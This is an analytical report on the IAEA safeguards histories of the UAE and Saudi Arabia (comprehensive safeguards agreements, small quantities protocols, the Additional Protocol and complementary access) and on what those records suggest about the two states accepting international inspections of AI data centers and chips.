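# What the nuclear safeguards records of the UAE and Saudi Arabia say about accepting inspections of AI data centers

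## How nuclear inspections work and what an AI compute inspection would be

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects civil nuclear programs to check that no state diverts their material to weapons. Its inspectors have much wider rights in the United Arab Emirates than in Saudi Arabia. The UAE signed the Additional Protocol, the widest standard set of inspection rights, on 8 April 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Further nuclear commitments from UAE* (2009). Saudi Arabia kept a reduced form of inspection until 2024 and still refuses the Additional Protocol, according to an account by the Arms Control Association (2026), a US advocacy group, of the nuclear agreement that the US and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026. Some researchers now want outside inspectors to visit AI data centers too. Whether the two nuclear records can predict how either state would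 receive them depends first on exactly what each state accepted or refused, because the three nuclear instruments differ widely in what they let an inspector do.

### The comprehensive safeguards agreement

Treaties commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The main one is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) with the IAEA. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and visits the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In the IAEA's template for a CSA, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the state's central commitment is to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, whether on its own territory or under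 its control elsewhere.

The work resembles a stock audit. The state sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material, supplies design information for each facility, and then reports changes as they happen. Inspectors check whether the reports are right. UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections check the initial report, later changes to it, and material about to enter or leave the country. Most inspections are routine. In these, inspectors compare the state's reports with its own records, verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material, and look for the cause if any is unaccounted for. Special inspections take place when the state has reported an unusual loss, or when the IAEA cannot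 conclude from the reports and routine visits so far that the program is peaceful. The IAEA and the state must agree on arrangements before a special inspection.

Inspections under a CSA apply only to sites where nuclear material is present, according to the Arms Control Association, so they can miss parts of a nuclear program. A workshop that builds centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, may contain no uranium. Uranium mines are excluded too, because ore does not count as nuclear material. IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements* also limits the agency to the minimum information it needs to do its job. Special inspections could in principle reach other sites, but Baker says that investigating a suspect site is much harder politically under a CSA than under the Additional Protocol.

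### What a Small Quantities Protocol suspends

More than 100 states with very little nuclear material have signed a Small Quantities Protocol (SQP), according to an IAEA guide for such states. The SQP attaches to a CSA and suspends most of the CSA's working procedures, which spares the state and the agency the effort of inspections where there is almost nothing to inspect.

Under the original 1974 text, a state qualified if it kept no nuclear material in a facility and its total holdings stayed below certain limits. UNIDIR lists these as 10 metric tons of natural uranium, 20 metric tons of thorium, and one kilogram of "special fissionable material", a category that includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The one-kilogram limit applies to a weighted total. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, so 5 kilograms at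 20% would reach the limit. Below 20%, the multiplier is five times the square of the enrichment. At 5% enrichment that is 0.0125, so 80 kilograms would reach the limit.

These are small amounts, but the 1974 text also suspended the initial report and all inspections, so the IAEA had no way to verify that a state qualified for the exemption. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that in practice the agency would grant an SQP unless it had information that called the state's eligibility into question. The original text also required a state to tell the IAEA about a new facility only six months before nuclear material went in, by which time a reactor could be nearly finished.

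Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, took these problems to its Board of Governors in 2005. According to UNIDIR, he offered the Board a choice between abolishing SQPs and tightening them, and the agency preferred abolition because it could then treat every state with a CSA alike. The Board chose to tighten them. In its decision of 20 September 2005, it called the old SQP a weakness in the safeguards system. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) reproduces the decision and the new wording.

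| | CSA with the 1974 SQP | CSA with the 2005 SQP | CSA with no SQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report of all nuclear material | Suspended | Required | Required |
| Ad hoc and special inspections | Suspended | Allowed | Allowed |
| Routine inspections | Suspended | Suspended | Allowed |
| When the state must report a new facility | Six months before material enters it | On the decision to build | On the decision to build |
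| When the SQP stops operating | Holdings pass the limits, or material enters a facility | Holdings pass the limits, or the state decides to build a facility | Does not apply |

The Board could not impose the new text on the 76 states that, by the IAEA's count, already had SQPs in force, because each had to agree to the change. It resolved to approve only the revised version in future, and the director general wrote to the existing holders to ask that they amend their SQPs or give them up. A state that still had the 1974 text some years later had not acted on a direct request, so the date a state gave up its SQP is some evidence of its attitude to inspectors. By 2025, Yemen was the only state in the Middle East that UNIDIR could find still using the old version.

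An SQP can also lapse without being rescinded. According to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the United Arab Emirates and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), the UAE's became non-operational on 16 February 2017. It was formally rescinded later. The date given for the end of an SQP can therefore differ by several years, depending on which event the writer means.

### Why the Additional Protocol exists

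Even inspections under a full CSA, with no SQP attached, failed to detect Iraq's large secret weapons program. IAEA teams working with a UN commission uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency had been inspecting Iraq's declared facilities every year and had noticed almost nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The Arms Control Association also cites North Korea, whose illicit program came to light in the early 1990s, as a case that showed ordinary safeguards were insufficient.

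The inspectors in Iraq had been doing the job they were given, which was to check declared material. That task is bounded, because inspectors compare a list with what is in the storeroom, and a shortfall is evidence. They have no such list when they search for undeclared activity, and even if they visit every declared building and find every gram in place, they learn nothing about a building the state never mentioned. To find that building, the agency needs leads and then a right to go and look. According to Baker, the leads come from tips that national intelligence services choose to pass on and from the agency's own limited information. Baker's review of the record finds that the CSA system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, while CSAs combined with Additional Protocols have had no known major failure. The evidence for the second finding is limited, because Baker counts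 at most a few known attempts at serious violation against the strongest systems, and an undiscovered attempt would not appear in the count.

In 1997, member states agreed on a remedy, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), which is a standard text for states that already have a safeguards agreement. Each state signs its own version, called an Additional Protocol (AP). *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Powell, 2002) explains the articles in detail. Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, sent this analysis to the president along with the American version. The American version follows the model with some additions, the most notable of which lets the United States exclude inspectors from activities with direct national security significance. States without nuclear weapons do not get this exclusion.

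The AP works in two stages. In the first, the state must declare far more than its nuclear material: research on the fuel cycle that involves no such material, every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture of items such as centrifuges, uranium mines, imports and exports of specified equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Much of this is due within 180 days. By Powell's reasoning, this breadth makes cheating harder, because a government hiding the early stages of a weapons program has to keep many more declarations consistent with one another and with what other states tell the agency.

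### Complementary access and its limits

Inconsistencies lead to the second stage, known in the AP as "complementary access", which means visits beyond the inspections that a CSA allows. According to Powell's analysis, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically" verify a state's declarations through these visits. On nuclear sites, it may selectively visit any place to check that nothing undeclared is there. It may also visit declared locations off those sites, such as research laboratories and factories, to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

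The agency must generally give 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already visiting a site for a routine or ad hoc inspection, or to verify its design, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The notice must be in writing and give reasons. If the visit concerns an inconsistency, the state normally gets a chance to explain it first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Visits take place during working hours, and state officials may accompany the inspectors if they do not slow them down. The AP also requires the state to issue long-term, multiple-entry visas within a month of a request, so that it cannot use visas to delay a short-notice visit.

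These powers do not give inspectors access to every place at any time. The IAEA can name any location in the country, declared or not, and ask to take environmental samples there, because traces of uranium or plutonium in dust can show what went on in a building. But if a state is unable to let inspectors into such a location, or into the laboratories and factories, it may instead make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means. The AP also provides for sampling across wide areas, which the Arms Control Association lists among the protocol's tools. The Board of Governors must approve this sampling first, and when Powell wrote in 2002, nobody had put the arrangements before the Board.

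Under a separate article, the agency must agree to "managed access" if the state requests it. Managed access limits what inspectors see or do to keep weapons-relevant knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercially sensitive information. The state and the agency settle the measures case by case. Powell's analysis lists examples that the United States and the IAEA worked out together. Staff may clear sensitive papers from offices, drape covers over equipment, log off computers, confine sampling to the purpose of the visit, and in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the location. The United States negotiated that list as a nuclear-weapon state, and another country could not assume it would get the same one. Managed access is still the part of nuclear practice that comes closest to addressing the concerns of a data center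 operator, who has customers' data and valuable software on the premises.

These commercial worries are as old as the NPT. Germany and Japan feared that inspections would cost their industries money and expose their know-how to competitors that did not face the same inspections. In 1967, the United States first offered to accept inspectors at its own civil plants, which Powell considers critical to winning the two countries over. It made a similar offer with the AP in the 1990s, after many other states had urged it to.

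When a state has both a CSA and an AP in force, the IAEA can reach its "broader conclusion", a yearly finding that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared activity. For a state with only a CSA, the agency vouches only for the material that the state declared. The difference matters to neighbors and suppliers because they are usually more worried about undeclared material.

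The AP remains voluntary, so a state breaks no treaty by declining one. States that decline are now in the minority, however. The Arms Control Association reports that 144 states and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, have ratified one. A state can also stop applying an AP after accepting it. Iran applied one under the 2015 nuclear deal and suspended it in 2021.

### What an AI compute inspection would check

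In an AI compute inspection, outside inspectors would visit a data center to check its AI chips, or how the operator uses them, against an agreed rule. "Compute" is the field's word for processing power. In the simplest version, inspectors count the chips and compare the total with the number the operator declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes a more demanding version, in which inspectors confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips or their built-in security features, and compare their findings with the data center's usage reports. On the same visit, inspectors could also check whether chips sold under export controls are still where the buyer said they would be.

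The case for such visits starts from distrust between rivals. Baker imagines a few leading countries agreeing that an independent auditor must approve any high-risk training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) in advance. A country that kept to this while a competitor secretly ignored it would fall behind without becoming any safer. Each country would therefore want a way to catch the others cheating, but nobody can tell from outside a building what its chips are computing. Baker examines one approach, which uses monitoring mechanisms in the chips themselves, and concludes that even this would presumably require people on site to confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact.

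An AI compute inspection would focus on chips rather than software or staff because chips are physical, expensive and scarce, and the largest AI systems need enormous numbers of them in one place. Belfield notes that the nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This concentration is the basis for the proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. The condition would apply to any state that buys its chips abroad. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less useful if developers learned to spread training across many small sites or to get the same results with far less computing.

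The nuclear distinction between declared and undeclared sites also applies to AI data centers, at least on paper. Baker distinguishes diverting chips to undeclared locations, running chips at undeclared locations, and tampering with chips at known ones. Counting or examining chips in a declared data center resembles inspection under a CSA, while looking for undeclared data centers is closer to the purpose of the AP. If the parallel holds, "accepting AI inspections" involves at least two different concessions, and a government might readily make the first but refuse the second outright. This is an inference from the nuclear case, and it would fail if hidden data centers turned out to be much easier to find than hidden centrifuges.

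There is a further parallel with the SQP, again by inference, in how AI rules might exempt small developers. Belfield expects the rules to apply only above a threshold of computing power, with 10^26 operations for a single training run as the emerging standard in 2024, to spare smaller developers the burden. Such an exemption is reasonable, but the SQP's history suggests that inspectors need a way to check who qualifies as small, which the IAEA lacked for three decades.

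Baker wrote in a 2023 study that governments would probably be less willing to pay for verification in AI than in the nuclear field because AI security was a relatively low priority, though the gap might narrow as the risks became more pressing. Baker was more hopeful about secrecy. Nearly every state has told inspectors where its nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases, so states should be able to accept disclosing where their data centers are.

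Baker named the lack of relevant precedents and legal authorities as one of the main obstacles to AI verification. Belfield, writing in September 2024, put trial inspections of data centers last among five phases in building an international AI agency, and warned that such institutions may take years or decades to set up. Baker and Belfield both treat international inspection of AI chips as something yet to be created, but their works are too old to show whether any government has agreed to it since. Baker advised starting with a limited system and expanding it later, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

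## The UAE's record

Nuclear inspection in the UAE also began small. The country joined the NPT in 1995, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United Arab Emirates*. The treaty requires members to bring a CSA into force within about 18 months, but the UAE took eight years. It signed its CSA on 15 December 2002, and the agreement entered into force on 9 October 2003, according to the IAEA's treaty records. Some states were even slower, and 11 NPT members still had no CSA in force at the end of 2018, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019).

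The UAE also had an SQP, so for years its CSA had little practical effect. The dates suggest this was the laxer 1974 version. The 2005 version would have lapsed once the UAE decided to build a reactor, but the country's SQP stayed in effect until February 2017, when the first reactor was nearly finished. IAEA inspectors verified the UAE's initial inventory only that spring. If this reading is right, the UAE kept the old SQP for more than 13 years, and for most of that time the IAEA was asking states to amend or rescind it. On that measure alone, the UAE looks no more welcoming to inspectors than Saudi Arabia. The big difference is that the UAE accepted the AP in the meantime.

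### Why Abu Dhabi had trust to earn

In October 2003, the month the CSA took effect, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The parts came from the network of A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment program, who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. US President George W. Bush said in February 2004 that Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir had used a Dubai computer company as a front and handled the network's shipping.

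IAEA inspectors working under a CSA had little chance of catching this trade, because centrifuge parts contain no nuclear material. Although the network was not serving an Emirati weapons program, any company or government considering selling nuclear technology to the UAE had reason to ask whether the technology would stay in the country.

The UAE made its main promises before it bought a reactor. In April 2008 it published a nuclear energy policy. According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and IAEA sign Additional Protocol to Safeguards Agreement* (2009), one of the policy's main pillars was a decision to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment makes uranium usable as fuel for most reactors, and further enrichment makes it usable in a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. A state that does neither has to import its fuel but lacks the two usual routes to weapons material.

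The UAE submitted its request for an AP to the IAEA's Board of Governors in February 2009, and the Board approved the text in March. Hamad Al Kaabi, the UAE's representative to the agency, signed it with ElBaradei on 8 April. At the time, the UAE still described its nuclear program as something it was evaluating. The AP entered into force on 20 December 2010.

Also in 2009, the UAE concluded a 123 agreement with the United States, which US law requires before significant civil nuclear exports. The UAE renounced enrichment and reprocessing in this agreement too, though it kept a right to seek new terms if a neighbor got better ones. *The UAE is a successful non-proliferation model for nuclear newcomers* (Eid, 2025) argues that this commitment made possible a partnership with KEPCO, a South Korean utility whose reactors use US-patented technology. The UAE also wrote the renunciation into its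 domestic law.

Eid also credits the UAE with inviting an IAEA peer review of its nuclear preparations and publishing the findings, which few other states in the region have done.

None of this dealt directly with smuggling, the problem that Khan's network had exposed. The AP's trade declarations are little help because smugglers don't declare their shipments. Stopping them depends on customs officers and licensing. *Establishment of Nuclear Export Controls in Newcomer States* describes the UAE's response, which included a 2009 nuclear law and a regulation on the import and export of nuclear and dual-use goods. In January 2022, the UAE wrote to the IAEA about its adherence to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules among supplier countries, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 20 January 2022 received from the Permanent Mission* (2022).

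Eid otherwise presents the UAE as a model but finds weaknesses in these controls. The emirates apply the export control list inconsistently, authorities have overlapping jurisdictions, and Dubai's free trade zones remain vulnerable. These weaknesses may carry over to AI more directly than anything at the UAE's reactors, because inspectors who had to confirm that imported chips were still in the country would depend partly on the same customs and free-zone authorities. Eid does not discuss chips, so this connection is an inference.

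### From the Additional Protocol to a working plant

Between December 2010 and February 2017, the UAE had both an Additional Protocol (AP) and a Small Quantities Protocol (SQP) in force. The IAEA could therefore ask for short-notice visits while most of the ordinary accounting of nuclear material remained suspended.

The Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), which the UAE set up in 2009, used these years to prepare. Alhashimi, Brion and Al Shehhi, who all worked at FANR, describe in *The Evolution and Future of the UAE's Safeguards Systems* (2023) how it recruited staff, wrote regulations, tested its accounting systems and ran workshops for companies that held nuclear material. In their account, the SQP gave a new regulator time to learn, a more favorable view of these protocols than the IAEA took in 2005.

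Meanwhile, a South Korean consortium built the UAE's only nuclear plant, at Barakah, with four reactors of a South Korean design, the APR-1400. The UAE's small quantities protocol (SQP) became non-operational on 16 February 2017, presumably because fresh fuel was arriving or about to arrive. The UAE then had to give the IAEA a full initial inventory of its nuclear material. *IAEA verifies UAE nuclear material inventory* (World Nuclear News, 2017) reports that inspectors visited Barakah and other places that used small amounts of nuclear material. The IAEA later confirmed that the inventory was complete.

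In 2020 the UAE became the first Arab country to operate a nuclear power plant, according to its mission to the UN. The following year it completed the last of its subsidiary arrangements, which set out in detail how the agency and the state apply a safeguards agreement. It also rescinded the SQP, effective 6 September 2021, more than four years after the protocol had stopped operating. All four reactors now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

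### What hosting inspectors requires

FANR is the IAEA's main counterpart in the UAE. It keeps the national register of nuclear material, sends the state's reports to the IAEA, and arranges access for inspectors. *UAE Safeguards* (Qassim, Al Suwaidi and colleagues, 2018) reports that FANR had to make arrangements with other national authorities so that inspectors arriving on short notice were not delayed. Some visits come with as little as two hours' notice, so a guard waiting for instructions could in effect refuse access.

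FANR also had to identify everyone in the country who held nuclear material or did anything that the AP makes declarable. By 2023, according to Alhashimi and colleagues, it was overseeing about 80 organizations that used nuclear material outside the power plant. Their reports originally went into Microsoft Excel. Custom accounting software came next, and FANR adapted it to produce reports in the IAEA's format when full safeguards began in 2017, according to Al Shehhi and Brion's *UAE Safeguards Implementation*. The smaller holders now file through a website that checks their entries before they submit them.

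FANR checks Barakah's site declaration in the first quarter of each year, before it sends the annual AP update to the IAEA. It also carries out about one safeguards inspection of its own there each quarter. *Safeguards Licencing at Nuclear Facilities in the UAE*, from APSN, a network of safeguards authorities in the Asia-Pacific, reports that planning included the IAEA's seals and cameras from an early stage, which let inspectors work with little disruption to the plant. It advises other countries to settle early who will pay for the equipment. *The United Arab Emirates Engagement with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Al Agbari, Bartak and Brion, 2014), a FANR paper, found that involving the IAEA during construction reduced costs and staffing needs.

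The UAE depends on imported fuel and technology, so it also has obligations to its suppliers. Alhashimi and colleagues count ten nuclear cooperation agreements, which generally require FANR to coordinate consents, notifications and reports with the exporting country. Delays can be expensive for the plant.

FANR's own inspections far outnumber the IAEA visits on public record. Mayyeri reports in *UAE Confirms Full Compliance With IAEA Nuclear Non-Proliferation Requirements* that the regulator carried out 48 safeguards-related inspections in 2025 and another 98 on import and export controls. These are a national authority's checks on its own licensees, so they give little evidence of how the UAE treats foreign inspectors, but they do show how much domestic work supports an international inspection. FANR's director general said 78% of its inspectors are Emirati nationals, according to Aletihad's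 *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026), although Eid considers the wider nuclear program still reliant on foreign staff and training.

If AI compute inspections followed this pattern, a national regulator would do most of the counting and foreign inspectors would check its figures. Belfield proposes a similar division of labor, in which an international agency certifies each state's regulation of AI. The UAE probably knows how to build such a regulator because it built FANR, but it had about eight years between founding FANR and the start of full safeguards.

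### How often the IAEA has visited

The IAEA publishes worldwide inspection totals, but it normally gives counts for individual states only in the restricted part of its annual report to the Board. A copy of the report for 2018 is available on a law blog and contains the only public counts for the UAE that this comparison can use. Comparable figures for the years since Barakah began operating do not appear to be public.

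| IAEA activity in 2018 | UAE | Jordan | Kuwait | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspections | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to verify a facility's design | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Complementary accesses | 2 | 1 | 0 | No AP |
| Person-days of inspection | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AP declarations received | 91 | 15 | 36 | No AP |
| Estimated cost to the IAEA | €603,000 | €352,000 | €73,000 | €47,000 |
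| Broader conclusion | Not yet | Yes | Yes | No AP |

The two complementary accesses matter most here because they show that the IAEA used its wider rights under the Additional Protocol and that inspectors got in. But two visits in one year are little evidence of how the UAE handles a difficult request, and the IAEA's tables do not list the locations or the notice given. Worldwide, the agency made 183 such visits in 51 states that year, 41 of them in Iran.

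The 91 declarations are a poor measure of openness. Only Japan, Bahrain and Eswatini submitted more, and Bahrain and Eswatini had no nuclear facilities at all. Saudi Arabia's zeros are just as easy to misread, because it had an SQP in operation and no facilities under safeguards, which left almost nothing for the agency to inspect routinely.

### Thirteen years to the broader conclusion

The IAEA first reached its broader conclusion for the UAE in its report for 2022, 13 years after the UAE signed the Additional Protocol and 12 years after it began applying it. Paraguay received its first in the same report, which brought the total to 74 of the 134 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

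To reach this finding, the agency must evaluate everything it knows about a state's nuclear activities, carry out complementary access where necessary, and resolve every anomaly it finds. The most likely reason for the long wait is that the UAE's program kept changing. The initial inventory came in 2017, the first reactor started in 2020, and the last subsidiary arrangements followed in 2021. *UAE Safeguards Experience to Facilitate IAEA Activities* (Al Suwaidi, Frears and colleagues, 2024) treats the finding as recognition of FANR's work during these changes, which is fair, though Al Suwaidi, Frears and colleagues work for FANR.

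The IAEA reached the broader conclusion sooner for some other Arab states. By 2018 it had done so for Kuwait, Jordan, and Libya, which had once been Khan's customer. So the UAE's record is good but less exceptional than some descriptions imply.

The UAE received the same finding for 2023 and 2024, according to Aletihad's *UAE maintains IAEA's Broader conclusion for 3rd consecutive year* (2025). That article and Al Hammadi's *UAE receives IAEA's highest recognition for nuclear safeguards* both describe the finding as confirmation that all declared material is in peaceful use. This understates it, because the broader conclusion also covers undeclared material. It is less clear whether the UAE kept the finding for 2025, because the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a total of 75 states for that year without listing them.

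After the finding, the IAEA began to apply "integrated safeguards" in the UAE, which combine its powers under the CSA and the AP. It can inspect less often under this approach because it has more confidence that nothing is hidden. Wide access therefore brought the UAE a practical benefit as well as a good reputation. But the benefit came late, and a government weighing AI inspections might not value a similar reward if it had to wait more than a decade. A new AI inspectorate would also start without the IAEA's decades of experience. Both points are inferences from the nuclear case.

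### The 2026 attack on Barakah

In 2026, a drone hit an electricity generator outside Barakah's inner perimeter. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Calls for Strengthened International Protection of Peaceful Nuclear Facilities* (2026) describes the strike as one of several terrorist attacks launched from Iraqi territory. According to the ministry, nobody was hurt, radiation stayed at normal levels and all reactors remained in a safe state.

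The UAE took the matter to the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, visited the country, including Barakah. Aletihad's *FANR board advances key regulatory priorities* (2026) reports that he commended the nuclear program during the visit. The Board of Governors then held an extraordinary meeting at the request of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. At the meeting, the UAE asked other states to condemn the attacks, restated its full support for the agency, and reserved the right to respond to threats.

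The ministry reported no effect on inspections but did not explicitly say that they had continued as normal. Grossi's visit is weak evidence that they had, because a tour by the agency's head is a diplomatic event in which inspectors verify nothing. Yet the government had an obvious security argument for keeping foreigners away from the site, and it still chose to bring in the agency's most senior official.

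Iran, by contrast, cut back its cooperation with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, the EU was complaining that the agency still could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium. The UAE had a much easier choice because it had no such material to account for and wanted the agency's support against whoever had launched the drones.

### One foreign-built plant

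Almost everything known about how the UAE treats inspectors at a major site comes from Barakah. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the country has no enrichment or reprocessing plant and no highly enriched uranium, so it lacks the kinds of sites that cause the worst disputes elsewhere. The reactors are a South Korean design with US-patented technology. If an inspector learned too much about them, it would mainly harm foreign companies, which are used to IAEA inspections at home.

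The UAE also made its promises when they were easiest to carry out. In April 2009 it had no reactor, so it could plan the cameras, the visas and the regulator's powers before anyone had a working routine to protect. Data centers that are already running and hold customers' data and software would be harder to open on the same terms. The UAE has since gone further, telling other states in a speech by its Mission to the UN (2025) that ratifying the AP is "indispensable".

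The UAE's support for nuclear inspections therefore looks sincere, or at least consistent. A closer precedent for AI would be a case where inspectors asked to enter a site that the government wanted to keep closed, but the public nuclear record contains none.

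## Saudi Arabia's record to the end of 2024

Saudi Arabia offers no such case either, because IAEA inspectors had no ordinary right to visit anything there until the end of 2024. The kingdom joined the NPT in 1988, seven years before the UAE, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). Its comprehensive safeguards agreement was due about 18 months later but entered into force on 13 January 2009, nearly two decades late. A small quantities protocol then suspended most of the agreement for almost 16 years.

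### An exemption obtained just in time

Many other states were late too. PBS (2005) reported that about 30 NPT members still had no standard safeguards agreement in June 2005, when Saudi Arabia was seeking its own. Saudi Arabia's request for an SQP was awkwardly timed, because ElBaradei had just told the IAEA's Board of Governors that SQPs were a problem.

Western governments urged the Saudis to allow some monitoring anyway. The Saudis refused, and the IAEA's Board had no choice but to approve the exemption, according to Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections*. Seventy-five other states already had the same exemption, among them Vatican City and Trinidad and Tobago. The New York Sun's *Nuclear Watchdog Exempts Saudis From Inspection* reports that IAEA officials saw no reason to doubt the Saudis' claim that they had nothing worth inspecting. *Saudi Nuclear Intentions and the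 IAEA Small Quantities Protocol*, from the US watchdog group POGO, called the request opportunistic and noted that the European Union, the United States and Australia feared a loophole for states seeking weapons.

The Board approved the CSA and its SQP on 16 June 2005, and Saudi Arabia signed both that day. Three months later the Board stopped approving SQPs with the 1974 wording. The Saudi SQP was not yet in force, because the kingdom took another three and a half years to tell the IAEA that it had completed its domestic procedures. It could have switched to the revised text during that time, but in 2009 it brought the original SQP into force, with an exemption that the Board had called a weakness in 2005.

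This was unusual among the six Gulf monarchies. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), which gives the position as of September 2025.

| State | CSA in force | SQP | AP in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | May 2009 | Revised text from the start | July 2011 |
| Kuwait | March 2002 | Revised text since July 2013 | June 2003 |
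| Oman | September 2006 | Revised text since December 2024 | No |
| Qatar | January 2009 | Revised text from the start | No |
| Saudi Arabia | January 2009 | 1974 text until December 2024, none since | No |
| UAE | October 2003 | Inoperative from February 2017, rescinded September 2021 | December 2010 |

Saudi Arabia was slow to give up the old SQP, but it was not the only slow state in the Gulf. Oman kept the old version until 6 December 2024, 25 days before the Saudi SQP ended. Kuwait also had the old version but gave it up in 2013, which makes it a better comparison than Qatar. Qatar's CSA took effect eight days after Saudi Arabia's, with the revised SQP, but this is weak evidence of Qatar's attitude because the Board was probably no longer offering the old text when it approved the Qatari agreement.

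### What the exemption left in place

IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2009) sets out the Saudi CSA in two parts. Part I contains the promises, most importantly to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. Part II covers how those promises are checked, and the SQP suspended all but five of its articles.

Saudi Arabia still had to report imports and exports of uranium and thorium for nuclear purposes, and could do so once a year. It also had to send design information for any new facility to the IAEA, but only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors had no right to visit the facility and check it against that information.

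Part I remained in force, so the Board kept one emergency power. It could call on Saudi Arabia to take an action without delay if it decided that the action was "essential and urgent" for verification. There is no public indication that it ever used this power.

Because of these gaps, the agency eventually stopped drawing yearly safeguards conclusions for every state with the old text. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that this includes even the limited conclusion that declared material remains in peaceful use. Thirteen states were still in this position in June 2025.

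IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) lists four Saudi terms between 2011 and 2024 on the Board of Governors, the body that had asked states to give up the old SQP. The kingdom also welcomed IAEA advisers, and in 2018 the agency completed a review of Saudi preparations for nuclear power, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such advisers help the host government but do not verify anything.

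### The Riyadh research reactor

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Saudi Arabia's first reactor project on 5 November 2018, according to Saudipedia's *What Is the Low Power Research Reactor Project?* (2026). The research reactor is in Riyadh, and an Argentine company worked on it. It has a capacity of 100 kilowatts, compared with 1.4 million kilowatts for each of the two power reactors the kingdom plans to build. Arab News' *Crown Prince launches project to build Saudi Arabia's first nuclear research reactor* reported that construction had already begun at the time of the launch and was due to finish by the end of 2019.

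Even this small reactor put the SQP at risk, because the SQP would stop operating under either of two conditions. The first was that Saudi holdings exceeded the quantity limits. The reactor is designed to use uranium enriched to 2.1%. The SQP formula multiplies the weight of that uranium by five times the square of its enrichment, or about 0.0022, so Saudi Arabia could have held roughly 450 kilograms of the fuel before reaching the one-kilogram weighted limit.

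The exemption would also have ended once Saudi Arabia had any amount of nuclear material in a facility. A reactor of any size counts as a facility, so loading the first fuel into the core would have been enough. Saudi Arabia also had to give the IAEA six months' notice before bringing the fuel in.

Saudi Arabia could not keep its exemption if it ran its reactor. Grossi said so while the SQP still applied. He is quoted in The Express Tribune's *IAEA in wide-ranging talks with Saudi Arabia on tougher nuclear checks* as saying that once the kingdom introduced nuclear material, "we will have to have a stronger safeguards system".

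But the old SQP set no deadline for loading the fuel, so Saudi Arabia could build the reactor, leave it empty and remain exempt indefinitely. Under the 2005 text, the decision to build would have ended the exemption by 2018 at the latest, so the older wording gave Saudi Arabia at least six extra years.

AI rules could have the same flaw. If inspections began only when an operator switched on its chips, or when a training run passed a threshold, the operator would decide when inspectors could first enter. A duty that began when the operator decided to build a data center would be harder to postpone. This is an inference from the wording of the two SQPs. No Gulf government has proposed either rule for AI.

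### The yellowcake plant and al-Uyaynah

In 2020, press reports citing unnamed Western officials claimed that Saudi Arabia had accepted Chinese help to build a plant for milling uranium ore. Such a plant produces yellowcake, a concentrate that can be converted into a gas for enrichment. Saudi authorities denied the claim. Other press reports described a possible undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. The Arms Control Association, citing the US government's 2026 proliferation assessment, notes that Saudi Arabia declined to comment on the reports about al-Uyaynah.

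While the SQP was in effect, IAEA inspectors had no ordinary way to check either report. Ending the SQP left most of this problem unsolved.

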